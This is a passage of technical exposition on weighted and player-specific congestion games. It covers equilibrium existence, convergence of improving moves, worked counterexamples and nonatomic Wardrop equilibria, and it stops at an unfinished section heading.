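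So no outsider's cost can rise from below K to K, and no outsider's cost can increase if it was already K or more. All the group's members end up below K, including at least one whose cost was exactly K, so the sorted list becomes smaller. Improving moves by groups must therefore end, just as those by single players do, and they can end only at a strong equilibrium.

The assignment with the smallest list of all is a strong equilibrium. It is also Pareto efficient and minimises the highest cost that any player incurs. It is fair in a sense that network engineers use: any other assignment that lowers a player's cost from c must raise another player's cost to c or more.

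With unit weights, every pure equilibrium is strong, but with general weights this can fail even for two players and affine costs. In the example with the left and right links, there is a pure equilibrium with the heavy player on the left at a cost of 14 and the light player on the right at a cost of 8. Moving alone would raise the heavy player's cost to 16 or the light player's to 21. But if they swap links, their costs fall to 12 and 7.

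When unweighted players exchange places, the loads stay the same, but this exchange shifts one unit of load from left to right. The lower load on the left link more than compensates the light player for leaving the right link. The heavy player gains because the light player leaves the right link as it arrives. Moving alone, the heavy player would raise the load there from 1 to 3, but in the exchange the load rises only to 2. This cannot happen with unit weights, because any load that rises does so by at least the full weight of an arriving player.

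### Placing the heaviest players first

If all players have the same menu and share nondecreasing costs, we can construct an equilibrium by placing the players one at a time, from heaviest to lightest. Each player goes on the resource where its cost is lowest, given the players already placed. Scheduling theorists call this rule "longest processing time first". Gairing, Lücking and colleagues (2004), in *Computing Nash Equilibria for Scheduling on Restricted Parallel Links*, note that it yields an equilibrium on machines with different speeds.

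The proof shows that no placement gives an earlier player a reason to move. Suppose that the players placed so far are in equilibrium, and the next player, of weight w, chooses resource s. Players on other resources have the same costs as before, and s has not become more attractive to them. The only players who might object are those already on s. Take one of them, with weight v ≥ w, and let t be any other resource. Then

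c_t(x_t + v) ≥ c_t(x_t + w) ≥ c_s(x_s + w).

The first inequality holds because the earlier player is at least as heavy as the new one, and the second because the new player preferred s to t. The right-hand side is the cost that everyone on s now has, so the earlier player does not gain by moving to t. After sorting, the method computes only one cost for each pair of player and resource.

Game 2 has three identical machines and eight jobs, two of size 3 and six of size 1. Under the heaviest-first rule, the jobs of size 3 take one machine each. The next three jobs go to the empty machine, and the last three take one machine each, so every load is 4. If the lightest jobs go first instead, the six jobs of size 1 spread out evenly, and the two large jobs then join different machines. The loads are 5, 5 and 2, and a small job on a machine with load 5 can lower its cost from 5 to 3 by moving. The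 equilibrium that the heaviest-first rule produces in Game 2 also has the smallest possible makespan, but this is not true in general. Gairing and colleagues point out that finding the equilibrium with the smallest makespan is NP-hard.

### How long improving moves take

When players move on their own, the dictionary order guarantees that they eventually stop, but it gives only a weak bound on the number of moves. No assignment repeats, so n players with k resources make fewer than kⁿ moves. For ten players and ten resources, that bound is 10 billion, compared with 1,000 in the unweighted case. The ranking argument that gives 1,000 relies on Rosenthal's sum, so it does not carry over to weighted players.

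Even-Dar and colleagues found that the time to reach equilibrium depends heavily on which job moves next. In their model, jobs move one at a time. A controller decides which dissatisfied job may move, and that job picks its machine. The following bounds are for k identical machines that every job may use, when each job that moves picks its best machine.

| Next job to move | Number of moves |
|---|---|
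| the heaviest that wants to move | at most n |
| the one that has waited longest | at most n(n + 1)/2 |
| a random one that wants to move | at most n(n + 1)/2 on average |
| the lightest that wants to move | exponential in some games |
| any, if weights are whole numbers with sum W | at most W + n |

The first bound holds for the same reason the heaviest-first rule works. When a lighter job picks a machine, it never gives a heavier job already there a reason to leave, so each job moves at most once.

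The number of moves needed to reach equilibrium can depend on the order in which jobs move. For example, six jobs of sizes 9, 9, 3, 3, 1 and 1 start on the first of two identical machines, giving it a load of 26. If the heaviest job that can lower its load by moving always goes next, a 9, a 3 and a 1 move to the second machine, and the loads are equal after three moves. If the lightest such job goes next, both 1s, both 3s and one 9 move to the second machine, which leaves loads of 9 and 17. Then both 1s and one 3 move back, for loads of 14 and 12, and one of the 1s crosses again, which equalizes the loads after nine moves. With n jobs in pairs whose sizes triple from one pair to the next, the lightest-first order takes n²/4 moves.

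More machines make the lightest-first order much slower. Even-Dar and colleagues construct games with q = k − 1 different weights in which this order takes at least (n/q)^q/(2·q!) moves. They also prove that no order takes more than a constant times (n/q + 1)^q moves, so lightest-first is close to the worst possible order. Convergence is slow only when there are many different weights, and by the W + n bound some must be vastly larger than others. With only three different weights, for example, the number of moves is at most on the order of n³.

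The guarantees are weaker if machines differ in speed or jobs differ in which machines they can use. If weights and speeds are whole numbers, the affine potential starts at a value on the order of W² at most, and each move lowers it by at least 1/S², where S is the highest speed. The number of moves is therefore at most on the order of W²S².

For jobs whose weight may depend on the machine, Even-Dar and colleagues use the sum of 4^L over all machines, where L is a machine's load. When a job leaves a machine of load L for a better one, both machines end up with loads of at most L − 1, because weights are whole numbers. Their terms then add up to at most 2·4^(L−1), which is half of 4^L, so the sum falls by at least 2. The sum starts at 4^W or less, so this general argument gives only a weak bound on speed, of 4^W/2 moves.

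### Finding an equilibrium when menus differ

The heaviest-first rule can fail when menus differ. Suppose a player of weight 2 can use either of two identical machines and picks the first. A player of weight 1 who can use only the first machine then joins it. The heavy player now has a cost of 3 but would have a cost of 2 on the second machine. The proof for common menus relies on the new player having compared its resource with every alternative open to the earlier players, but here the light player cannot use the second machine.

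Gairing and colleagues avoided this problem for identical machines. Their algorithm starts from any assignment and treats the jobs as indivisible units of flow in a network that links each job to the machines it may use. It pushes jobs from overloaded machines to less loaded ones until no job would gain by moving, and it never increases the makespan. The running time is on the order of nkA(log W + k²), where A is the total number of options on all the menus. Because W appears only through its logarithm, huge weights add little to the running time. They left open the case of machines with different speeds.

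Fotakis and colleagues reported in 2019 that efficient methods for finding an equilibrium were known for only two kinds of weighted congestion game, both with single-resource strategies. In the first, all players have the same menu of resources and costs can be any nondecreasing functions of load. In the second, menus differ and each resource's cost equals its load. When menus differ and machines have different speeds, improving moves still lead to an equilibrium, but the known bounds on the number of moves grow with the size of the weights rather than with the number of digits needed to write them.

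Fotakis and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete when weighted players choose paths through a network, even if every road's delay equals its load. With unweighted players, repeated improving moves reach an equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time. The proof uses Node-Max-Cut, in which the weighted vertices of a graph must be divided between two sides so that no vertex could switch sides and have less weight among the neighbours on its own side. The hard cases are graphs in which each vertex neighbours only some of the others. A singleton game with two identical machines is the special case in which all vertices are neighbours, and it can be solved by placing the players from heaviest to lightest, each on the machine with the smaller load.

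Bigger steps also make the problem harder. In *MultiProcessor Scheduling is PLS-Complete*, Dumrauf, Monien and Tiemann (2009) prove that, for weighted jobs on identical machines, finding a schedule that no single step can improve is PLS-complete when each step can reach a sufficiently large set of other schedules.

### Costs that fall with load

The results so far assume that extra load never lowers a resource's cost. Without this assumption, unweighted players with common costs still have a pure equilibrium, but weighted players may not. The table shows what Harks and Klimm proved for weighted singleton games with continuous cost functions. "No" means that some games of that kind are exceptions.

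| Cost functions | Menus | Is a pure equilibrium certain? | Do improving moves always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nondecreasing | any | yes | yes |
| all nonincreasing | any | yes | yes |
| some of each | equal | yes | no |
| some of each | different | yes for two players, no for three | no |
| some neither nondecreasing nor nonincreasing | any | no | no |

The second row, where load never raises costs, follows from the earlier proof if we list the players' costs from lowest to highest instead. An improving move lowers the mover's cost. It can raise costs only for the players left behind, whose costs were already above the mover's new cost, so the list again becomes smaller.

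If costs can rise and then fall with load, even a game with two weighted players and two identical resources may have no pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose the players have weights 1 and 2, and each resource costs 1 at load 1, 3 at load 2 and 2 at load 3. The light player's cost is 1 when alone and 2 when sharing, so it prefers to be alone. The heavy player's cost is 3 when alone and 2 when sharing, so it prefers to share. If they share a resource, the light player leaves, and if they do not, the heavy player joins it. Two players of equal weight could not have opposite preferences like this, because each would face the same cost as the other, whether alone or sharing.

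Harks and Klimm show that every continuous cost function that is not monotonic allows such a chase for some pair of weights. Such a function must have a load x at which its cost is above c(0) and about to fall, or below c(0) and about to rise. In the first case, the players can have weights x and y − x, where y is just above x and c(y) is slightly less than c(x). The second player is so light that its cost when alone is close to c(0). Therefore c(y − x) < c(y) < c(x), so the light player wants to be alone and the heavy player wants to share. In the second case, their preferences are reversed.

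When some resources' costs rise with load and others' fall, a game with two players still has a pure equilibrium, whichever resources each player may use. The proof by Harks and Klimm starts with both players on the falling-cost resource that has the lowest cost when they share it. At most three best responses then lead to an equilibrium, provided the lighter player goes first if it wants to move.

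Three players can fail to have one. In the counterexample by Harks and Klimm, players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 4, and each can use two of the three resources:

- Players 2 and 3 can use F, which costs 0 if player 2 is there alone and 3 if player 3 is there, with or without player 2.
- Players 1 and 2 can use G, which costs 5 if player 1 is there alone and 1 if player 2 is there, with or without player 1.
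- Players 1 and 3 can use H, which costs 2 if either is there alone and 4 if both are.

The costs of F and H are nondecreasing in load, and the cost of G is nonincreasing. In each of the six assignments below, exactly one player wants to move, and the last move leads back to the first row.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Costs of players 1, 2, 3 | Improving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | G | H | 1, 1, 2 | player 2 to F, from 1 to 0 |
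| G | F | H | 5, 0, 2 | player 1 to H, from 5 to 4 |
| H | F | H | 4, 0, 4 | player 3 to F, from 4 to 3 |
| H | F | F | 2, 3, 3 | player 2 to G, from 3 to 1 |
| H | G | F | 2, 1, 3 | player 1 to G, from 2 to 1 |
| G | G | F | 1, 1, 3 | player 3 to H, from 3 to 2 |

In the two remaining assignments, all three players want to move, so the game has no pure equilibrium. The players' preferences form a cycle. Player 1 wants to be on G exactly when player 2 is there, player 2 wants to be on G exactly when player 3 is on F, and player 3 wants to be on F exactly when player 1 is on H. If player 1 is on G, it therefore prefers H once the other two have made their best choices, and if it is on H, it prefers G.

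If all players can use every resource, a pure equilibrium exists for any mix of nondecreasing and nonincreasing costs, and Harks and Klimm show how to construct one.

1. Put all players on the falling-cost resource that is cheapest for their combined weight.
2. If anyone there would gain by moving to a rising-cost resource, move the lightest player. It gains too, since it adds the least load to its new resource.
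3. Let the players on rising-cost resources make best responses among those resources until none of them wants to move.
4. Gather the remaining players on the falling-cost resource that is now cheapest for them, and go back to step 2.

Players who leave the falling-cost resources never want to return. Each departure reduces the load on these resources and so raises their cost. Players leave in order of weight, lightest first, so the most recent to leave is the heaviest of those who have left, and its return would lower the cost of a falling-cost resource the most. Even with its weight added, every falling-cost resource costs more than any rising-cost resource in use, so the lighter players have even less reason to return. Since no player returns, there are at most n departures, and the procedure ends.

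The paper, as it appeared online in May 2012, claimed that equilibria could be computed in polynomial time for these games and for two-player singleton games, but a correction in June withdrew this claim. The existence results stand, but the proof shows only that the procedure ends after finitely many best responses, and that number may be large when players have different weights.

Weighted singleton congestion games can lack the finite improvement property even when all players can use the same resources. Harks and Klimm give an example with two players, of weights 1 and 2, and five resources that both can use.

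| Load | Cost of G | Cost of F1 | Cost of F2 | Cost of F3 | Cost of F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Both players start on G at a cost of 3. The heavy player moves to F1 for a cost of 2, which leaves the light player alone on G at a cost of 10. The light player follows to F1, where both have a cost of 9. The heavy player then moves to F2 (cost 8) and the light player to F3 (cost 1). The heavy player joins the light player on F3 (cost 7), and the light player moves to F4 (cost 6). The heavy player returns to G (cost 5) and the light player joins it there (cost 3), completing a cycle of eight improving moves. The cycle depends on players accepting improvements that are not their best. If each had chosen its lowest-cost resource at the start, the heavy player would have moved to F1 and the light player to F3, which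 is an equilibrium.

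## Player-specific costs: equilibrium without a potential

When players share the same cost functions, pure equilibria exist even if the players have different weights. The proof relies on everyone on a resource having the same cost, which is often unrealistic. *Nash Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Ackermann, 2009) gives the example of vehicles with different speed limits, which need different times for the same stretch of road. With player-specific costs, a player who joins a resource to save a little may raise the cost of someone already there far above any cost the mover has had.

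Milchtaich proved that singleton congestion games with unweighted players and player-specific costs always have a pure equilibrium, provided that extra load never lowers anyone's cost. Some of these games have no potential function, so the proof needs a new method.

### A cycle of best responses

Milchtaich's example has three players and three resources. The table gives a version with rounder numbers, where x is the load and a dash marks a resource whose cost is too high for the player ever to use it.

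| Player | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | x + 3 | 3x |
| 2 | 3x | – | x + 3 |
| 3 | x + 3 | 3x | – |

Each player has a steep resource, which costs it 3 when alone and 6 when sharing, and a flat resource, which costs it 4 when alone and 5 when sharing. Being alone on the steep resource is therefore a player's best outcome, and sharing it is the worst. The following six moves are all best responses, and the last one leads back to the first row.

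| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Costs of players 1, 2, 3 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A | 4, 6, 5 | player 1 to C, from 4 to 3 |
| C | A | A | 3, 6, 5 | player 2 to C, from 6 to 5 |
| C | C | A | 6, 5, 4 | player 3 to B, from 4 to 3 |
| C | C | B | 6, 5, 3 | player 1 to B, from 6 to 5 |
| B | C | B | 5, 4, 6 | player 2 to A, from 4 to 3 |
| B | A | B | 5, 3, 6 | player 3 to A, from 6 to 5 |

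A potential function would have to fall with each of these moves and yet return to its starting value, which is impossible.

The game still has two pure equilibria. In one, each player is alone on its steep resource at a cost of 3, and in the other, each is alone on its flat resource at a cost of 4. In every row of the table, a second player could also lower its cost by moving, and its best response would lead directly to one of these equilibria. In the first row, for instance, player 2 could move to C and lower its cost from 6 to 4, leaving every player alone on its flat resource. The cycle continues only if the players move in the order shown.

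### Adding one player at a time

Milchtaich proves that an equilibrium exists by building one, adding players one at a time. Suppose n − 1 players are in equilibrium, and call their loads the base loads. Player n joins the resource where its cost would be lowest, which then has one player more than its base load. If a player on this crowded resource wants to leave, that player moves to the resource where its own cost would be lowest. The resource it left returns to its base load, and the one it joined becomes the crowded one. The process repeats until nobody on the crowded resource wants to leave.

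Each player moves at most once. When a player arrives at resource s, the load on s is one above its base load and every other resource is at its base load. After that, s never has more load than this and no other resource has less. The player's cost on s therefore never exceeds its level on arrival, and the cost of switching to another resource never falls below its level at that time, so the player has no reason to move again. Counting the newcomer's arrival, the chain has at most n steps.

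When the chain stops, the players who have moved are content for the reason just given. Anyone else on the crowded resource is also content, or the chain would have continued. The remaining players are on resources at their base loads, so their costs are the same as before the newcomer arrived. Their alternatives cost no less than they did then, so these players are still content.

Here is the longest possible chain for three players. Player 1 is on A and player 2 is on B, each at a cost of 1, when player 3, who can use only A, arrives. This raises player 1's cost to 5, so player 1 moves to B, where its cost is 4. Player 2's cost then rises to 4, so player 2 moves to C, where its cost is 3. Player 1 is now alone on B at a cost of 2, and nobody wants to move.

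Starting from no players and adding all n takes at most

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

steps, or 55 for ten players. The argument never compares one player's cost with another's, which is why it doesn't need common cost functions.

### Reaching equilibrium from any starting point

Milchtaich proved that from any initial assignment of all n players to k resources, some sequence of at most k·n(n + 1)/2 best responses leads to an equilibrium. For ten players and ten resources, the bound is 550 moves.

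The proof starts with all players fixed in place and releases them one at a time. Suppose no released player can lower its cost by moving, and the next player released moves to a resource that costs it less. The new resource then has one player too many, and the old one has one too few. A chain like the one above deals with the surplus in at most n moves. In a second chain, a player moves in to fill the gap and leaves another behind, which another player may fill in turn.

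During the second chain, every resource except the one with the gap is at its full load, which is fixed. A player who moves goes from one resource at its full load to another that its arrival makes full. Its cost falls with each move, so it can never return to a resource it has left, and it moves at most k − 1 times. The two chains together take at most n + n(k − 1) = nk moves, and summing this bound as the players are released bounds the total number of moves.

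Takazawa (2024), in *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities*, extends this work to games where each resource has a ranking of its users, and higher-ranked users impose extra but finite delays on lower-ranked ones. An equilibrium still exists even if the rankings differ between resources. If all resources use the same ranking, players can also reach an equilibrium in a polynomial number of improving moves.

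### Moves in random order

Players who choose best responses at random, with nobody directing them along the short path, reach an equilibrium with probability 1, provided that each best response available to a discontented player always has at least some fixed probability ε > 0 of being the next move. If a path of at most L such moves leads from every assignment to an equilibrium, the players have a chance of at least ε^L of reaching one within the next L moves, wherever they are. The probability that they have not reached one after mL moves is therefore at most (1 − ε^L)^m, which approaches zero as m grows.

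This argument gives little information about how long they take. In the three-player cycle, if both discontented players are equally likely to move next, each move ends the cycle with probability 1/2, so it takes two moves on average to end. But with ten players, ten resources and ε = 1/10, the general argument guarantees only a 10^−550 chance of reaching an equilibrium in every 550 moves.

In *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics in Player-specific Congestion Games*, Ackermann and Röglin (2008) looked for better estimates when each player can choose between just two resources. They represent such a game as a graph in which each resource is a vertex and each player is an edge joining the two resources that player can choose.

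If the graph is a tree (connected, with no loops), best responses in any order end within 2n² moves, where n is the number of resources. In this case, the game has the same improving moves as a game with common costs. We can construct that game by adding players one at a time, so that each new player brings one new resource. No earlier player uses that resource, so we can choose its cost function to match the new player's preferences.

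This construction fails if the graph is a single circle, because the last player connects two resources that are already there. Milchtaich's cycle occurs on a circle with three players. Ackermann and Röglin show that best responses on a circle can go on forever only if every player has the same steep-and-flat pattern, in the same direction around the circle. In any equilibrium of such a game, either all players use their steep resources or all use their flat ones.

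In any other assignment, as many players want to switch from steep to flat as from flat to steep. If the next mover is chosen at random from these players, the number of players on steep resources is equally likely to rise or fall by one. This number follows a random walk, which takes h(n − h) moves on average to get from h to either 0 or n. For three players that is 2, as before, and for 100 players who start half and half it is 2,500. Ackermann and Röglin prove that random best responses take at most on the order of n² moves on average in every circle game.

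Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that some larger games take an average number of moves that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the game. On a circle, a resource with two players has a surplus of one player, and an empty resource has a shortage of one. Surpluses and shortages travel around the circle and cancel when they meet, and new ones never appear. They designed a ring of n linked groups, each with 5n players, in which two surpluses on the same resource can sometimes create a new surplus and a new shortage. They simulated it for values of n up to 185, averaging 100 to 400 runs for each. The number of moves seemed to grow faster than polynomially, perhaps exponentially, but they could not prove this.

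### Adding weights

The insertion proof fails if players have different weights. If a light player joins a resource and a heavy player then leaves it, the resource ends up below its base load. It may then attract players from elsewhere, including some who have already moved.

Milchtaich found a game with three players, of weights 1, 2 and 3, that has no pure equilibrium. The table shows a simplified version. Each player who uses resource C has a cost equal to the load on C, and each player has one alternative to C.

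| Player | Weight | Cost of the alternative | Prefers C when | Prefers the alternative when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B: 3.5 | player 3 is on A (C costs 1 or 3) | player 3 is on C (C costs 4 or 6) |
| 2 | 2 | B: 2.5 alone, 5.5 with player 1 | player 1 is on B (C costs 2 or 5) | player 1 is on C (C costs 3 or 6) |
| 3 | 3 | A: 4.5 | player 2 is on B (C costs 3 or 4) | player 2 is on C (C costs 5 or 6) |

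Player 1 wants to be on C exactly when player 3 is not, player 3 exactly when player 2 is not, and player 2 exactly when player 1 is not. If player 1 is on C, player 3 must be off it, so player 2 must be on it, but player 2 wants to be on C only when player 1 is not. If player 1 is off C, the same reasoning leads to the opposite contradiction. The weights are essential to this pattern. For instance, player 1 is willing to share C with player 2 but not with player 3, which would be impossible if both added the same load.

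Three players and three resources are the smallest numbers for which this can happen. With only two resources, A and B, every sequence of improving moves ends, whatever the weights and costs. Suppose instead that the moves formed a cycle, and consider the move that brings the load on B to its highest level. The player who makes it prefers B at this load to A. In the rest of the cycle, B never has more load and A never has less, so this player never wants to return to A. This is a contradiction, because every player who moves in a cycle must eventually return.

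With two players and any number of resources, a sequence of best responses always ends. A player's cost rises only when the other player joins its resource. If the player already there then leaves for its best alternative, the one who joined is better off than before and has no better option elsewhere, so neither wants to move again. If no player leaves in this way, costs only fall, which cannot continue forever.

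Improving moves that are not best responses can cycle even with two unweighted players. Suppose player 1 has a cost of 1 when alone on A and 4 when sharing it, while B always costs it 2 and C always costs it 3. Player 2 has the same costs with A and B exchanged. If player 1 starts on C and player 2 on B, six improving moves can return them to the start: player 1 to B, player 2 to C, player 1 to A, player 2 to A, player 1 to C and player 2 to B.

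### Cost functions that restore convergence

In many applications, player-specific costs have a special form with stronger guarantees. The table shows three such forms. The factors a are positive, the constants b may differ between players, and the common cost functions are nondecreasing.

| Cost of resource r to player i | Unweighted players | Weighted players |
|---|---|---|
| a_i,r · x | improving moves end | an equilibrium exists for up to three players |
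| c_r(x) + b_i,r | improving moves end | an equilibrium exists for up to three players, but not always for more |
| a_r · x + b_i,r | improving moves end | improving moves end |

The form a_i,r · x describes links whose capacity differs from user to user. Gairing, Monien and Tiemann (2006), in *Routing (Un-) Splittable Flow in Games with Player-Specific Linear Latency Functions*, found a potential function for unweighted players that is a product instead of a sum. It multiplies together every player's factor a_i,r for the resource it uses and, for every resource, the factorial of its load:

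Φ = Π_i a_i,r(i) · Π_r x_r!

Here r(i) is the resource that player i uses. When player i moves from r to s, its factor changes from a_i,r to a_i,s, the factorial for r loses the factor x_r, and the factorial for s gains the factor x_s + 1. The product is therefore multiplied by

a_i,s(x_s + 1) / (a_i,r · x_r),

which is the mover's new cost divided by its old cost. An improving move makes this ratio less than 1, so Φ falls.

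This result fails if costs can include a constant term. Gairing and colleagues show that best responses can cycle with three players whose costs are linear with a constant. The cycle at the start of this section, with costs of 3x and x + 3, is an example. Without constants, doubling the load doubles every cost, so a player who prefers one resource when alone on either also prefers it when sharing either. This excludes the steep-and-flat pattern. The result also depends on each player using a single resource, because three players with costs a_i,r · x may have no pure equilibrium if their routes can consist of two links.

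With costs of the form c_r(x) + b_i,r, congestion on a resource affects all its users equally, but each player also has a fixed cost for using it, such as the distance they must travel to reach it. If the players are unweighted, we can add each player's fixed cost to Rosenthal's sum to get a new potential. When a player moves, this potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. Milchtaich (2009), in *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, shows that a common cost multiplied by a player-specific factor is equivalent, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which resource anyone prefers. The logarithm of the product potential above is a potential of this kind, with log x as the common cost.

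When players have weights, convergence is no longer guaranteed even if each player's cost is a common cost plus a player-specific constant. In *Congestion games with player-specific constants*, Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues (2007) constructed a weighted game of this kind with three players and three links in which best responses can cycle, but they proved that every such game with three players has an equilibrium. Milchtaich then found a game with eight players and five resources that has no equilibrium, and examples with only four players are now known.

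In the eight-player game, the choice of one player of weight 2 sets off a chain of responses from four others, which always gives the first player a reason to move. When this player uses resource 4, its cost is 2, but the responses leave resource 3 almost empty, and its cost there would be 1. If it moves to resource 3, the responses bring a player of weight 3 there too. The first player's cost is then 13.2, and it would be 13 on resource 4.

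An equilibrium is again guaranteed to exist if the common part of the cost is linear. The potential for weighted players with affine costs still works, because it includes each player's constant separately, so the constants can differ.

For weighted players with costs of the form a_i,r · x, improving moves can cycle. Gairing and colleagues give an example with weights of 1, 2 and 79, in which 23 improving moves across 11 links return the players to their starting assignment. Games with three players still always have an equilibrium. Milchtaich reported in 2009 that it was not known whether this is also true for more than three players.

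### How far existence extends beyond single resources

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific and Weighted Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) extends Milchtaich's theorem to games in which each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, so an equilibrium exists even in some games where players use more than one resource. A nonempty family of sets forms the bases of a matroid if, for any two sets S and T in the family and any resource e in S but not in T, there is a resource f in T but not in S such that replacing e with f in S gives another set in the family.

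All bases of a matroid have the same size. Single resources satisfy the condition because one can always replace another. The sets of exactly three servers out of ten also satisfy it, as do the sets of links that connect every point of a network without forming a loop. Routes usually don't satisfy it. If a driver can take either road a or roads b and c together, replacing a with b leaves only b, which is not a complete route.

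The proof uses the insertion method, but adds one unit of one player's strategy at a time instead of a whole player. It relies on a property of matroids. If the cost of one resource in a player's cheapest basis rises, the player can restore a cheapest basis by replacing at most that resource. As before, only one resource at a time has an extra unit, and each exchange moves that unit to another resource. Without the matroid property, a driver might leave a crowded road a for roads b and c, and then two roads could have an extra unit.

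Each time a unit moves, it goes to a resource with a lower cost for its player, so it never visits the same resource twice. If each player uses at most m resources, the construction takes at most n²km² moves. In the journal version of the paper, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking also show that a short sequence of improving moves leads from any assignment to an equilibrium. *Sensitivity Analysis for Convex Separable Optimization over Integral Polymatroids* (2016) extends the insertion method to a broader class of games, in which a player may place several whole units on the same resource.

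Ackermann and colleagues also proved that the matroid condition is the most general condition on the structure of the strategy sets that guarantees a pure equilibrium. With nonnegative costs, a player never needs a set that contains another available set, so these larger sets can be removed from any family of strategies. If the remaining sets are not the bases of a matroid, there is a two-player game with positive, nondecreasing player-specific costs in which each player's strategies form a copy of the original family and no pure equilibrium exists.

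The construction reduces every such family to a choice between one resource and two others by giving the remaining resources very low or very high costs. In this game, player 1 chooses between {x} and {y, z}, and player 2 chooses between {y} and {x, z}. The table lists player 1's cost first, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 chooses {y} | Player 2 chooses {x, z} |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses {x} | 20, 5 | 21, 24 |
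| Player 1 chooses {y, z} | 19, 15 | 22, 11 |

In each cell, one of the two players wants to move. From the top-left cell, player 1 switches to {y, z}, player 2 responds with {x, z}, player 1 returns to {x}, and player 2 returns to {y}.

This result concerns conditions on each player's set of strategies separately. Such conditions don't restrict how the two players' strategies overlap, and in this construction the resource that player 1 can use by itself is one of the pair that player 2 must use together. A condition that also restricts the overlap, or the cost functions, can guarantee equilibria for some families that are not matroids. The same boundary applies to weighted players with common costs.

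Without any such condition, player-specific costs impose almost no structure. *Representation of finite games as network congestion games* shows that every finite game is equivalent to one in which unweighted players with player-specific costs choose routes through a network. *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* shows that deciding whether such a network game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even for two players.

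## Nonatomic players: equal costs on every used resource

When players differ in both weights and costs, a game with only three players can lack a pure equilibrium, because each player is large enough to change what the others prefer. In a continuum, no single player changes any load by moving, and pure equilibria exist under mild conditions even if players differ in both weights and costs. If all players have the same costs, every equilibrium has the same total cost, and a short proof bounds how far this total can exceed the minimum.

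A split of the load is an equilibrium if, for every resource r that a player uses and every other resource s on its menu,

c_r(x_r) ≤ c_s(x_s).

If all players have the same menu, this condition holds in both directions for any two resources in use, so the two resources have equal costs. Unused resources cost at least as much. Economists and engineers call such a split a *Wardrop equilibrium*, after John Glen Wardrop, who introduced it in 1952 to model road traffic. If menus differ, players who share a menu still have equal costs, but players with another menu may have higher costs. Cost functions in this section are continuous and, except in one example, nondecreasing.

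### The equilibrium as a minimum

When the players are infinitely small, the sum of costs on each resource in Rosenthal's potential becomes an integral:

Φ = Σ_r ∫₀^{x_r} c_r(t) dt.

Moving a small amount δ from r to s changes Φ by about δ · [c_s(x_s) − c_r(x_r)]. No such move can lower Φ at its minimum, so the equilibrium condition holds there. Φ has a minimum because it is continuous and the possible splits form a closed and bounded set. Φ is also convex (bowl-shaped) because costs never fall with load, so any split that no small move can improve is a global minimum. The equilibria are therefore exactly the minima of Φ, as *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) notes, and standard convex optimisation methods can find them.

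If x of the 4 units in Game 1 use resource A, whose cost equals its load, and the rest use B, which always costs 4, then

Φ = x²/2 + 4(4 − x),

which falls until x reaches 4. All the load therefore goes to A. This is easy to check directly, because A costs less than 4 as long as anyone is on B. Everyone has a cost of 4, so the total cost is 16. The best split, two and two, costs 12, so the ratio is 4/3.

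The total cost, x² + 4(4 − x), has slope 2x − 4, whereas Φ has slope x − 4. The difference, x, is the harm that one more unit on A does to the x units already there. Nonatomic players ignore this harm, splittable players take some of it into account, and a toll can make everyone pay for it.

Whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the cost functions. Let x be the loads in an equilibrium and y any other loads that the players could produce, and fix every cost at its equilibrium level c_r(x_r). At these fixed costs, every player already uses its cheapest resource, so no reassignment can reduce the total:

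Σ_r c_r(x_r) · x_r ≤ Σ_r c_r(x_r) · y_r.

This is the *variational inequality*. If y is an equilibrium too, the same inequality holds with x and y exchanged, and adding the two gives

Σ_r [c_r(x_r) − c_r(y_r)] · (x_r − y_r) ≤ 0.

Costs never fall with load, so no term can be negative, and every term is zero. Each resource therefore has the same cost in both equilibria, and so does each player. If costs are strictly increasing, the loads are also the same. Otherwise the loads can differ. For example, if two resources always cost 1, every split of the players between them is an equilibrium.

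### When players differ

A potential may still exist when players have different costs, a question Dupont, Petit and Séguret study in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*. In their main model, a player's cost is a private cost, such as the distance to a resource, plus a congestion cost that is the same for everyone using the resource. If congestion depends only on the number of users, adding the private costs to Φ gives a potential, just as it does for unweighted players in finite games.

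The potential can fail when players contribute unequally to congestion. It requires that any two players on a resource affect each other equally, but a lorry delays a car more than the car delays the lorry. If a single number measures each player's contribution, multiplying that player's costs by the number makes the effects equal without changing which resource the player prefers, so the equilibria are still the minima of a function. With finitely many weighted players, this works only for special cost functions, such as affine ones.

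Rescaling generally fails when congestion depends on two or more independent quantities. For example, the wait at an electric car charging station might depend on both the number of cars and the total energy they need. Dupont, Petit and Séguret prove, without using a potential, that an equilibrium still exists.

1. They add a random term, scaled by a number σ, to each player's cost for each resource. With a suitable distribution, a player with private cost b_r and congestion cost h_r on resource r chooses it with probability e^(−(b_r + h_r)/σ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all resources.
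2. Any allocation of players determines the congestion costs, and these determine the choice probabilities, which give a new allocation. The Schauder–Tychonoff fixed-point theorem guarantees that some allocation reproduces itself.
3. They then let σ shrink to zero. In the limit, each player chooses its cheapest resource with certainty, provided that almost no players are indifferent between two resources.

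The equilibrium is unique if an increase in any of the quantities never lowers a resource's congestion cost. Suppose there were two equilibria with different congestion costs, and let p be the resource whose cost falls the most from the first to the second. Everyone who chose p in the first equilibrium has even more reason to choose it in the second, so p is at least as congested as before and its cost cannot have fallen.

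Without this condition, there can be infinitely many equilibria. Suppose players are spread evenly along a street from 0 to 1, with a resource at each end. A player's cost is its distance to the resource it chooses, minus the share of players who choose the same one. Any point s on the street gives an equilibrium in which everyone up to s uses the resource at 0 and everyone else uses the one at 1. A player at z has a cost of z − s at the resource at 0 and s − z at the one at 1, so players to the left of s prefer the resource at 0.

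### Why affine costs lose at most a third

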